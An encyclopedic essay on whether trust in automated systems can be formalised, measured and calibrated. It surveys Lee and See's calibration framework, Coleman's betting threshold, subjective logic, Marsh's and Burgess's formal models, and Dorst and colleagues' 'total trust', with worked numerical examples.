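# Whether trust in automated systems can be formalised and calibrated

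## What trust, reliance and calibration mean here

Researchers in engineering psychology, computer science and philosophy study trust in automated systems, or how far people should depend on machines that usually work but sometimes fail, such as autopilots, alarms and AI programs. Engineers in the field mostly treat trust as having a level, which can be too high or too low for a given machine. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can express that level as a number and adjust it to suit the machine.

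Suppose a doctor in an emergency department uses a program to read an X-ray of a patient's wrist, and the program reports no fracture. In past use, it gave the right answer for 92 of every 100 adult wrists. That figure is its reliability, which is how often a system does what people expect of it under stated conditions. The conditions must be stated because the same program may do much worse on children, whose bones are still growing. If the doctor sends the patient home because of the report, the doctor relies on the program. Reliance is an act that other people can observe.

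Trust is an attitude that the truster, here the doctor, holds toward the trustee, the program. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave the definition that researchers on automation still cite most: the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the program that make trust in it deserved, and reliability is only one of them. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, lists others, such as whether users can understand what the machine is doing, and argues that how much each property matters depends entirely on the setting. Reliability is nearly all that matters for the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor in an emergency, but someone may return a coffee maker that works perfectly if they cannot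 understand the instructions.

People's trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. A doctor with forty people in the waiting room may follow the program while doubting it. Another may think highly of it but never open it because it takes too long to load. Lee and See describe operators who likewise trust the automation but lack the time to engage it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much after advice from either. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found studies that measured trust by the share of suggestions programmers accept. Some of these studies had authors employed by the companies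 selling the tools. The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of trust, because many programmers say they distrust the accuracy of these assistants and use them anyway.

### Where the question came from

One of the question's two origins is the study of people who run automated plants, ships and aircraft. In the 1970s and 1980s Sheridan argued that trust might shape how people deal with automation much as it shapes how they deal with each other. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), ergonomists took up the idea of a correct level of trust in the 1980s. Laboratory experiments on operators' trust followed through the 1990s. The motive was practical. Lee and See open with two accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it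 drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. Lee and See also describe the opposite failure in paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

The other origin is in computer science, among people who wanted programs to decide which other programs to deal with. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, complained that researchers building groups of cooperating programs assumed every program would behave well. This assumption works in a laboratory, but Marsh thought it would fail on open networks where some participants are incompetent or malicious. In a telephone network, choosing which neighbouring node should carry a call is already a question of trust, and the Internet Worm of 1988 had spread partly through connections that computers accepted because they came from "trusted"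 hosts. Marsh wanted to give each program an explicit value for its trust in others, revised with experience. Marsh conceded that trust might be too complex to formalise in this way, but thought even a failed attempt would be useful, since nobody would know without trying.

An ergonomist studies the trust an operator already has and asks whether it is well placed. Marsh was working with a program that had no trust, so he first needed a formula to give it some.

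### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe well-placed trust. It is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. They draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, where the diagonal represents good calibration. Over-trust lies above the diagonal. A doctor who expects the program to be right on 99 wrists in 100, when the true figure is 92, over-trusts it. A doctor who expects 60 is below the diagonal, in what Lee and See called distrust and later writers call under-trust. The newer term is better because a well-calibrated person would strongly distrust a bad program. Over-trust tends to produce misuse, which means relying on the system where it isn't capable enough, and under-trust tends to produce disuse.

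A person can have high trust in automation without over-trusting it. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people with a weak tendency caught 18.7%. This is only one surprising result, but it is some evidence against inferring over-trust from a person's general tendency to trust. Trust can also be well calibrated without resting on good reasons. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a person who has no evidence about a system but happens, by luck, to trust it to the right degree.

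Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the hospital tries three versions of the program, right on 60, 80 and 95 wrists in 100, and the doctor expects 78, 80 and 82. The doctor's trust is about right on average, but it barely rises as the program improves, so the doctor over-trusts the worst version and under-trusts the best.

Specificity is the degree to which trust depends on the particular function or occasion. With high functional specificity, the doctor trusts the program to find fractures but doubts its estimates of a child's bone age. With high temporal specificity, the doctor trusts the program less on a night when the only working scanner produces blurred images, and more again the next morning. Someone whose trust lacks specificity trusts the whole product to the same degree, whatever the function or occasion.

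The diagonal requires trust and capability to be measured in the same unit. The wrist examples meet this requirement only because they describe the doctor's trust as an expected number of right answers. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which rests on beliefs but is not itself a belief. Their definition gives no way to tell whether a doctor's rating of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire is above or below 92%. Resolution is easier to test, because checking whether ratings rise when the program gets better doesn't require converting them into percentages.

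### Calibrated trust and calibrated forecasts

Statisticians use "calibrated" for something else. A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Let the X-ray program give each wrist a probability of fracture:

| Program's stated probability | Number of wrists | Wrists with a fracture |
|---|---|---|
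| 70% | 100 | 70 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A program that gave each of the 200 wrists a 40% probability of fracture would also be perfectly calibrated, since 80 of them are fractured. It would not help doctors decide which patients to treat, because every patient would have the same forecast.

A program's forecasts are calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, whether or not a doctor ever sees them. Calibrated trust also depends on how a person interprets the forecasts. A doctor who treats every 70% forecast as a certain fracture over-trusts a well-calibrated program and puts 30 healthy wrists in plaster for every 100 such forecasts. If a badly calibrated program gives a 90% probability when fractures occur 70% of the time, a doctor who has learnt this and reads its 90%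 as 70% can still have well-calibrated trust in it.

### The two claims in dispute

Most formal work rests on the view that trust depends on an agent's understanding of how reliable its environment is, where the environment is everything outside the agent on which its plans depend, including machines, other people and institutions. Bergstra and Burgess (2009), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define trust as an agent's expectation that another agent will keep a promise, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes this expectation as an assessment built up from past experience, and allows a simple device with no experience to start from a fifty-fifty guess. If trust is an estimate of this kind, a track record can show that it is wrong, as when a doctor has watched the program get 92 wrists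 in 100 right and still expects 60. Many philosophers reply that such an estimate is not yet trust, because trust can be betrayed as well as disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them.

An opposing claim is that nobody can quantify trust or truth in universal terms, or encode them as algorithms. This means that no number holds for every observer and every situation, though anyone can put a number on their own trust in the X-ray program. The claim covers truth because a track record is a list of answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. For a wrist, a later scan can show which mark is correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker at a fork in the fog, with a storm coming, whose software correctly identifies the shorter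 path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips and injures their head. Whether the advice was good depends on what the hiker should have been trying to achieve, which the software's record on distances cannot settle. Decision theorists call such a problem a large world, meaning that nobody can list all its possible states, options or consequences in advance. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for small worlds, where such a list exists, but object that researchers have applied it to large ones without checking that it still applies.

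Both claims could be true, and Bergstra and Burgess come close to holding both. They define trust as a probability, but call such valuations "entirely subjective" and say that no agent can compute one without ad hoc choices of several free parameters. Two agents could then apply definite formulas to the same evidence and reach different levels of trust. The remaining disagreement is over whether anything outside the agents determines which of them is right, as an engineer with a test record thinks the record does.

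### Defining, measuring and correcting trust

People on both sides tend to conflate three questions: whether trust can be formally defined, whether it can be measured, and whether it can be corrected when it is wrong. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. Bergstra and Burgess define trust precisely but warn that agents normally have too little evidence to estimate reliability properly. Psychologists routinely measure trust with questionnaires, but Everett and colleagues point out that these often mix questions about trusting a system with questions about whether it is reliable. As a result, there is no agreed account of what the scores measure.

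*How Much Trust is Enough?* assumes that calibrating trust requires measuring it, which seems too strong. A hospital could publish the program's error rate on children's wrists and then check whether doctors overrule it more often than before when it is wrong, and no more often when it is right. This would test appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes from trust, without asking the doctors how they feel.

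A recent prototype shows how each step can go wrong separately. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to define, measure and correct its users' trust while they work. The definition is a subtraction:

$$\Delta_t = \mathcal{H}_t - \mathcal{M}_t$$

$\mathcal{H}_t$ is an estimate of the user's trust at step $t$, and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. The gap $\mathcal{H}_t - \mathcal{M}_t$ counts as over-trust if it is above a threshold $\tau$, under-trust if it is below $-\tau$, and good calibration if it is in between. The designer picks the threshold. With estimates of 0.9 for the user and 0.7 for the system, the gap is 0.2, which is over-trust if $\tau$ is 0.15 and good calibration if $\tau$ is 0.25.

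The measurement is weaker than the definition because the program has to estimate both the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. It estimates trust from whether the user accepts the chatbot's output, with an effective weight of 0.845, and from the user's own ratings, with a weight of 0.155. The formula's trust term therefore mostly measures reliance, which Lee and See carefully distinguish from trust. The estimate of trustworthiness starts from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task in hand, which Ding and colleagues themselves list as a fault. An observer then judges how strongly each event counts for or against the system.

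As for correction, they logged 144 steps over fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their design prescribed explanations for users who trusted too much, but the logs supported correcting the chatbot's answer instead, which narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed, a very small sample. A better answer can also close the gap by raising $\mathcal{M}_t$ to $\mathcal{H}_t$, without teaching the user when to doubt the machine.

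## The case that trust is an agent's estimate of how reliable its environment is

Ding and colleagues could subtract a chatbot's trustworthiness from its user's trust only because they put both on one scale from 0 to 1. The usual justification for a shared scale is that trust is itself an estimate of reliability. The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave this view its standard form in 1988, when he defined trust as the level of subjective probability the truster assigns to someone performing a particular action, before the truster can check and while the truster's own plans depend on it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, reject the definition but quote Gambetta's explanation that we call someone trustworthy when the probability is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation".

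The probability is subjective because it belongs to the truster. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) distinguishes frequencies in past data from Bayesian beliefs, which an agent revises as evidence arrives. The doctor's trust in the X-ray program is a belief of this kind, whereas the program's 92 right answers in 100 are a frequency.

### How high the probability must be

Another sociologist, James Coleman, worked out how high is high enough. Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from 1981–82, treated placing trust as a bet. Let $P$ be the probability that the trustee performs, $G$ what the truster gains in that case, and $L$ what the truster loses otherwise. The bet is worth $PG - (1-P)L$ on average, so someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should take it when

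$$\frac{P}{1-P} > \frac{L}{G}, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad P > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The same decision is the starting point for the treatment of trust by Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990).

Coleman's main example is a telephone call to Hambros, a London merchant bank, late on a Friday. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release a Norwegian owner's ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager at Hambros arranged the payment within minutes, without a signed agreement. He knew exactly what the bank could lose, but the gain was the owner's future business, which was harder to price. Suppose it was worth £10,000. The threshold for the probability of repayment is then 200,000/210,000, or about 0.952. A manager who expected 19 in 20 such owners to repay should have refused, because 0.95 is just below that threshold.

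When the possible loss is small, the threshold can be very low. Someone who is lost may ask a passer-by who probably doesn't know the way, because they lose almost nothing by asking. Few people would call that trust. An earlier definition by the psychologist Morton Deutsch excluded such cases by requiring the possible loss to exceed the possible gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this requirement arbitrary, since people also trust when little is at stake. It seems better to say that trust is $P$ and the threshold governs reliance. The lost traveller relies on the passer-by with little trust, whereas the Hambros manager needed a great deal of trust to rely on the shipowner.

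$P$ has to come from somewhere, and the simplest source is a track record. Suppose the hospital has tried the X-ray program on 20 wrists, and it was right on 18. A doctor who starts with no idea of its reliability can treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then turns $r$ successes and $s$ failures into a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible reliabilities, and the mean of the curve is the probability that the next answer will be right:

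$$P = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The doctor's estimate is 19/22, or about 0.864, after 18 successes and 2 failures, and 181/202, or about 0.896, after 180 successes and 20 failures. Both records show 90% success, but the shorter one moves the estimate less from the starting guess of one half.

Now suppose a correct reading saves the doctor one unit of time and a wrong one wastes seven. The threshold is 7/8, or 0.875, so the same 90% record justifies relying on the program after 200 wrists but not after 20. By relying on it, the doctor would lose about 0.09 units per wrist on average after 20 wrists, but gain about 0.17 after 200. If the record stays at 90%, the estimate reaches the threshold at 30 wrists (28/32), though a doctor who began with a higher opinion of the program could reasonably reach it sooner.

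Coleman's explanation that trusters look for information to move their estimate well away from the point where the decision could go either way fits this arithmetic. When they have no record of their own, they often rely on somebody else's. In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's hay baler breaks with rain on the way, and a stranger bales the whole field in return for the petrol because a neighbour knows them both. Coleman points out that the stranger trusts the neighbour's judgement, which is different from trusting the farmer's ability and honesty. An agent that learns from reports therefore also needs to estimate how reliable the reporter is.

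### Ignorance and distrust

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. A doctor who knows nothing about the program and starts from a uniform prior expects it to be right half the time. A doctor who has seen it get 100 of 200 trials right expects the same, but has learned that the program is useless.

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang devised a notation that keeps these two apart, called subjective logic. Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, replaces the single probability with an opinion, made up of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. Each opinion also carries a base rate $a$, the probability the truster would use with no evidence at all. For $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

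$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \quad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \quad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}, \quad P = b + au.$$

$W$ is the weight of the starting guess, in units of observations. Setting $W=2$ and $a=1/2$ reproduces the uniform prior:

| Right | Wrong | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.864 |
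| 180 | 20 | 0.891 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.896 |

*A network-centric approach for estimating trust between open source software developers* labels high disbelief as distrust and high uncertainty as lack of trust. The two call for different responses. A doctor who has watched a program fail 100 times should stop using it, while a doctor who knows nothing about the program should test it.

Engineers still use this arithmetic. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) applies it to assurance arguments, which are structured cases that a system is fit to use, and notes that with a higher $W$, it takes more evidence to reduce uncertainty. An engineer who sets $W$ to 10 gets 0.767 for the record of 20 wrists and 0.881 for the record of 200, and would still rely on the program only in the second case.

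Subjective logic, however, does not change the decision on a single bet. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) gives formulas for converting an opinion into a Beta distribution and back, so the two contain the same information, and Coleman's rule uses only the mean. The uncertainty term adds a reason to gather more evidence before betting, but it shrinks with every observation, whether or not the observed cases resemble the next one.

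### Knowing when a system fails

Suppose a sensor on a harbour wall tells a ferry pilot whether the channel is clear. It has failed on 10 of the last 100 days, and all 10 were among the 20 foggy ones. A pilot who counts only successes and failures, ignoring the fog, estimates the sensor's reliability at 91/102, or about 0.892, with an uncertainty of just 0.02. With the same stakes as before, a gain of 1 when the sensor is right and a loss of 7 when it fails, this pilot relies on it every day. Over 100 days like these, the pilot gains 90 and loses 70, a net gain of 20.

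A pilot who knows about the fog should have full trust in the sensor on clear days but trust of only one half in fog, which is far below the threshold for relying on it. This pilot therefore relies on the sensor only on the 80 clear days and gains 80, four times as much as the first pilot gains with the same sensor and stakes.

The second pilot's full trust in the sensor on clear days depends on knowing how it works, for instance that it uses a beam of light, which water droplets scatter. Separate tallies for clear and foggy days would give only 81/82, or about 0.988, for clear days. The same knowledge gives the pilot a reason to keep a separate tally for fog but not for Tuesdays, although choosing which past cases to count is not always this easy. The pilot can also make predictions about conditions with no record, for example that smoke from a burning warehouse will blind the sensor. If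 next month is foggy half the time, the second pilot expects the sensor to work on 75 days in 100, while the first still expects 89.

I think the best version of the estimate view is that trust is a set of expectations about how a system will perform under different conditions. The agent forms these expectations from some understanding of why the system works and corrects them using the system's track record.

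### A program that chooses whom to deal with

An agent also has to turn its estimates into decisions, and Marsh's formalism of 1994 was an early attempt to make a program do both. Program $x$ keeps a general trust value for every program $y$ it meets, from −1 for complete distrust to just below +1. Marsh left out +1 itself because complete trust would be blind. For a particular job $\alpha$, program $x$ works out a situational trust:

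$$T_x(y,\alpha) = U_x(\alpha) \times I_x(\alpha) \times \widehat{T_x(y)}$$

$U$ is how useful the job is to $x$, $I$ is how important it is, and $\widehat{T_x(y)}$ is an estimate of general trust from past dealings. Program $x$ cooperates if the result is at least as high as this threshold:

$$\frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence of } y + \widehat{T_x(y)}} \times I_x(\alpha)$$

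Suppose usefulness is 0.8, importance 1, risk 0.5 and competence 0.6. If general trust is 0.7, situational trust is 0.56 and the threshold is about 0.38, so $x$ cooperates. If general trust is 0.4, situational trust falls to 0.32 and the threshold rises to 0.5, so $x$ declines.

The formalism showed that a program could have something like trust and act on it. But importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it never affects the decision. And $x$'s situational trust in $y$ rises when the job becomes more useful, even if $y$ is no more reliable. Situational trust therefore mixes an estimate of reliability with the stakes, which Coleman's rule keeps separate. As a result, a track record can't show that a value for situational trust is wrong, as it could for an estimate of reliability alone.

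Marsh's later writing distinguishes more clearly between reasoning about whether to trust someone and deciding to. He compares trust to light, which physicists can describe in two ways. While people are still reasoning, trust is a matter of degree, much like a probability. Once they decide, it is all or nothing, because they have either crossed a threshold or not.

### The cost of checking

In both Coleman's and Marsh's accounts, the truster decides only whether or not to trust. In practice, a doctor can also rely on the program but check every tenth image. Burgess's Promise Theory allows for this. He proposed it in 2004 to describe software agents that maintain computers in data centres without central control. In the theory, an agent can promise only its own behaviour, and whoever receives the promise assesses whether the agent keeps it.

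In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess divides trust into two components. One is assessed trustworthiness, the estimate from past experience, which can also draw on hearsay and determines whether the receiver deals with an agent at all. The other is the rate at which the receiver then checks on it. A receiver that trusts completely doesn't look, and a suspicious one looks often. Burgess gives the rate as

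$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(V_R - V_S - \text{risk})}{\rho}}$$

Here $v$ is how often the receiver checks. $V_S$ is the receiver's assessment of how well the sender will keep its promise, which is compared with $V_R$, the receiver's assessment of its own effort in accepting the promise. The risk term is the part of the gap between them that the receiver chooses to accept. $\rho$ is how involved the relationship is, and it acts like mass, so a larger $\rho$ means less checking for a given gap. If the quantity in brackets is negative, the receiver needn't check.

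With $V_R = 0.9$, $V_S = 0.5$, $\rho = 0.2$ and no accepted risk, the hospital checks the program twice a day, if the day is the unit of time. If it accepts 0.3 of the 0.4 gap as risk, it checks once a day. If the gap doubles to 0.8 and it accepts no risk, it checks about 2.8 times a day. The theory measures the work of checking by the square of the rate, so the work doubles when the gap doubles. It is therefore misleading for Burgess to call checking relatively cheap because the rate grows only as the square root of the gap.

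Agents with different resources should then check at different rates even when their estimates agree. Burgess gives the example of a battery-powered self-driving vehicle, which has to ration the energy it spends watching its neighbours in a way that a program in a data centre does not.

The idea that trust saves the work of checking is plausible and useful. The square root is much less secure. Burgess describes trust as a currency that one can measure like energy, and the derivation is in Burgess and Dunbar (2025), in *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes*. It begins with the textbook physics of a moving body, where the work that a force does on a mass $m$ turns stored energy $V$ into energy of motion:

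$$dV = F\,dx = m v\,dv = d\left(\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2\right)$$

They then use the same symbols for trust, "with only a renaming" in which $V$ becomes trustworthiness and $v$ becomes the rate of attention.

They argue that checking takes effort, that agents have limited effort, and that a history of kept promises lets them check less. They assume the rest, above all that a relationship has something like mass and that attention responds to mistrust as a body responds to a force. They present the result as dimensional analysis, which derives a formula from the units of its quantities. But Burgess says that the units of $\rho$ are arbitrary, so a rate of checking proportional to the gap would be just as consistent as one proportional to its square root. The square root therefore comes from Newton's mechanics. To establish it for trust, someone would have to measure how often people check on systems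 that they trust to different degrees.

### What Wikipedia's editors did

Burgess's main data come from Wikipedia, which publishes the history of every page. In *Causal evidence for social group sizes from Wikipedia editing data*, Burgess and Dunbar (2024) analysed 827 pages and just over 260,000 users. Editing came in bursts, so they split each page's history into episodes wherever a pause lasted at least a day and was about ten times longer than the recent average gap between edits. For each episode they counted the users involved and the signs of contention, adding one whenever a user undid the previous edit and one for each combative keyword in a comment.

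Contention peaked in groups of about 8, and the most common group size was about 4. The topic made little difference, as pages on cabbages or mathematics that had existed long enough saw as much contention as pages on politics. Automated programs made more than a fifth of the edits, and leaving them out made the groups slightly smaller. In NLnet's interview *Mark Burgess* (2024), Burgess recalls expecting the usual story, that people come together to help because they trust one another. He concluded instead that people come back to a page because they mistrust what others will do to it, and leave when the arguing wears them out.

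A formula with these two forces in it fits the data closely:

$$\psi = \frac{4}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\sqrt{\nu}\,e^{-\nu}}{\langle N\rangle}, \qquad \nu = \frac{2\beta(N-1)}{\langle N\rangle}$$

$\psi$ is the relative frequency of groups of size $N$, and $\langle N\rangle$ is the size at which contention peaks. The square root represents people joining to check on others, and the exponential represents people giving up. The adjustable number $\beta$ reflects how well people tolerate contention and comes out close to 1.

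The fit is less exact than it sounds. The curve peaks at $\nu = 1/2$, which corresponds to a group of $1 + \langle N\rangle/4\beta$ people. With $\langle N\rangle = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, that is 3 people. The later paper by Burgess and Dunbar lists 3 in its table of predictions but gives the peak as 4 in its text.

A bigger problem is that the study didn't measure trust, but inferred mistrust from reversals and sharp comments. People also gather to edit a footballer's page on the day of a transfer because there is news to add. Many processes in which people join and then drift away would produce a curve that rises quickly and tails off. The square root in this formula also depends on group size, so a good fit doesn't test whether an individual's checking rises with the square root of a gap in trustworthiness. Burgess and Dunbar themselves warn against treating the statistical law as a cause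 of any one person's behaviour. The study is therefore weak evidence for this theory of trust, though it is decent evidence that groups of editors have a typical size.

### Whether the word "trust" adds anything

Wentworth (2023) argues in *On Trust* that if trust is an estimate of reliability, people mostly don't need a separate word for it. If Alice claimed that a drug prevents cancer, Wentworth would ask what process led her to say so and whether that process tends to produce true claims. He would ignore the claim if she got it from a news report, but take it seriously if she were the sort of friend who checks the statistics in medical papers. He sees no further role for trust after that assessment. He finds the phrase "I decided to trust her" baffling because he thinks people's beliefs should be settled by evidence, not by a decision.

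His best guess is that the phrase refers to an implicit contract, in which one person agrees to believe and the other agrees to tell the truth or be punished. He thinks such contracts rarely help. Many people can't tell whether their own claims are true, so they would break the contract by accident, and anyone who discovers a mistake has a reason to hide it.

One commenter replied that the phrase makes sense in security engineering, where a trusted component is one that can break the system's security. In that sense, trusting Alice with the cookie jar means letting her guard it alone, which a person can decide to do. In the terms used here, that is reliance, so the reply is compatible with the estimate view, in which evidence determines the estimate and the truster decides whether to act on it.

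The economist Oliver Williamson had already made a similar case about commerce. He argued that when people are calculating risks, "trust" is a friendlier word for the calculation, and that the word should be kept for family, friends and lovers. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. But they think trust is a structure of beliefs about what the other party can do, what they are willing to do, and what the circumstances allow. The probability comes from those beliefs. They imagine a father who is anxious about the boy walking his daughter home. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for a probability. A theory that begins with the probability can't explain why those facts matter to him and the colour of the boy's car doesn't.

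The difference also affects what people do next. Suppose a doctor can ask either of two colleagues for a second opinion on an X-ray. The first would read it correctly 90% of the time but has only a 60% chance of getting round to it. The second would read it correctly 60% of the time and has a 90% chance of getting round to it. If the two factors are independent, each colleague has a 54% chance of delivering a correct reading. The doctor should remind the first and train the second, but cannot work that out from the 54% alone.

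This is a good objection to Gambetta's single number, but a weaker one to the idea that trust is made of estimates. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, rewrote Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory with a separate probabilistic belief for each part. In their logic, competence trust is A's belief that B is able to do a task, and disposition trust is A's belief that B is willing. In their example, Alice has 10 dollars and can invest them with Bob, who would then have 40 dollars to keep or split equally. Alice stands to gain 10 or lose 10, so by Coleman's rule she should invest if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to share. Bob is certainly able to share, so her decision depends on her estimate of his willingness. The richer account has a drawback, since Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check every statement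 in the full logic, though algorithms exist for restricted versions.

*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, which examines how language models delegate tasks to other agents, describes those agents by their capability, reliability and willingness. Willingness here means only a disposition to carry out the work instead of neglecting or abandoning it.

Wentworth and his opponents also disagree less than they seem to. When he asks where Alice got her claim, he is asking about her competence and motives. Castelfranchi and Falcone call beliefs about these "trust" and want to keep the word, while he would rather list the beliefs. Either way, the truster needs more than a tally of successes and failures, because a tally would not distinguish a colleague who forgot to look at the X-ray from one who looked and missed the fracture.

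## The case that trust can be defined as willingness to let another decide

Some philosophers and AI researchers define trust as willingness to let another decide. A patient, for example, may be sure that a surgeon should choose the operation while having no idea how often the surgeon chooses correctly. These writers ask which decisions the truster would hand over to the trustee, then work out what the truster must believe for that to make sense.

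### Copying an expert's probabilities

The simplest way to hand over a judgement is to copy someone else's. If the weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, a person with no better information may as well adopt 70%. Philosophers call this rule Reflection. Write $\pi$ for the truster's probabilities and $P$ for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Reflection then requires

$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho,$$

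so a truster who learns that the expert's probabilities are $\rho$ adopts $\rho$ on every question.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain why Reflection fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose a hospital has two radiologists, Ann and Ben, and one of them, the expert, reads wrists much better than the other. The doctors don't know which one is the expert, and Ann is 90% sure that she is. If a doctor learns that Ann is the expert, Reflection requires the doctor to adopt all of Ann's probabilities, including her 90% for being the expert. But the doctor has just learned that she is, so the doctor's probability must be 100%. Reflection therefore rules out deferring to anyone who might have such doubts, however good they are.

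Under a popular repair, New Reflection, the truster adopts the probabilities the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. Ann's 90% becomes 100% and the contradiction disappears. Dorst and colleagues think this repair is too weak. Suppose Ann and Ben are each 80% sure that the *other* is the expert. Either would change their mind on learning that they were the expert, so a doctor who starts at fifty-fifty satisfies New Reflection. But if the doctor lets the expert bet at even odds on who the expert is, the expert always bets on the wrong person.

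### Total trust

This losing bet suggests a better definition. For Dorst and colleagues, a truster defers to an expert when the truster would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with their own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, while the gains and losses remain the truster's, so the definition doesn't cover an expert who is better informed but has different goals.

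In the earlier example, Ann is 90% sure that she is the expert, Ben is 80% sure that he is, and the doctor thinks each equally likely to be. Sending all the children's X-rays to Ann would gain 1 if she is the expert and lose 3 if Ben is. The doctor expects this to lose 1, so declines and gets 0. If a manager who knows which of them is the expert can pass the decision to that person, Ann would accept, because $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, and Ben would decline, because $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$. The doctor therefore expects $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ from leaving the decision to the expert, compared with 0 from making it alone. With other stakes this advantage can shrink to zero but can't reverse, because the expert's probabilities are closer to the truth than the doctor's, whether the expert is Ann or Ben.

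Dorst and colleagues found a condition on the truster's beliefs that matches this willingness exactly. They call it total trust:

$$E_\pi\big(X \mid E_P(X) \ge t\big) \ge t \quad \text{for every quantity } X \text{ and every threshold } t.$$

Here $E_\pi(X)$ is the truster's expectation of $X$ and $E_P(X)$ is the expert's, where $X$ can be anything with a numerical value, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the profit from a bet. Given that the expert's expectation is at least $t$, the truster's must be at least $t$ too. The truster may be more confident than the expert. For example, a doctor who learns that the expert is at least 90% sure that Ann is the expert can become certain that she is, which Reflection would forbid.

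Dorst and colleagues prove that, when the number of possible states is finite, a truster totally trusts an expert if and only if the truster would let the expert choose in every decision problem. For one half of the proof, suppose total trust fails because the truster expects only 90 from $X$ on learning that the expert expects at least 100. Suppose also that the choice is between $X$ and a sure payment just below 100, close enough that none of the expert's possible estimates falls between the payment and 100. The expert will choose $X$ exactly when the expert's estimate is at least 100. In those cases the truster expects only 90 from $X$, so the truster would do better to always take the payment. For the other half, Dorst and colleagues show that whenever a truster would do better by keeping a decision, total trust fails for some quantity.

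### How demanding "every" is

Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be enough to trust the expert on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones. Two of the co-authors, Husic and Fitelson, found a counterexample with the help of a computer. It has three possible states and a bet that pays 29 in state 1, loses 3 in state 2 and loses 13 in state 3:

| | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Probability of state 3 | Expected value of the bet |
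|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truster | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert, if state 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert, if state 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert, if state 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

On any yes-or-no question, if this truster learns that the expert's probability is at least x, the truster's own probability will be at least x too. But the expert would take the bet in all three states, and the truster expects to lose it. Similarly, a doctor could trust a program on each diagnosis separately and still have good reason not to let it choose a treatment whose value depends on several diagnoses.

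A small change in the expert's opinions can make total trust impossible for everyone. Suppose the expert's probabilities for three states, in sixteenths, are 8, 4 and 4 if state 1 is actual, 5, 8 and 3 if state 2 is, and 4, 4 and 8 if state 3 is. Someone who thinks the states equally likely can totally trust this expert. If the probabilities for when state 2 is actual change to 6, 8 and 2, no one can. For example, a bet might pay 5 in state 1, lose 1 in state 2 and lose 10 in state 3. The altered expert accepts this bet only if state 2 is actual, when the bet loses 1, so no one gains by letting the expert decide.

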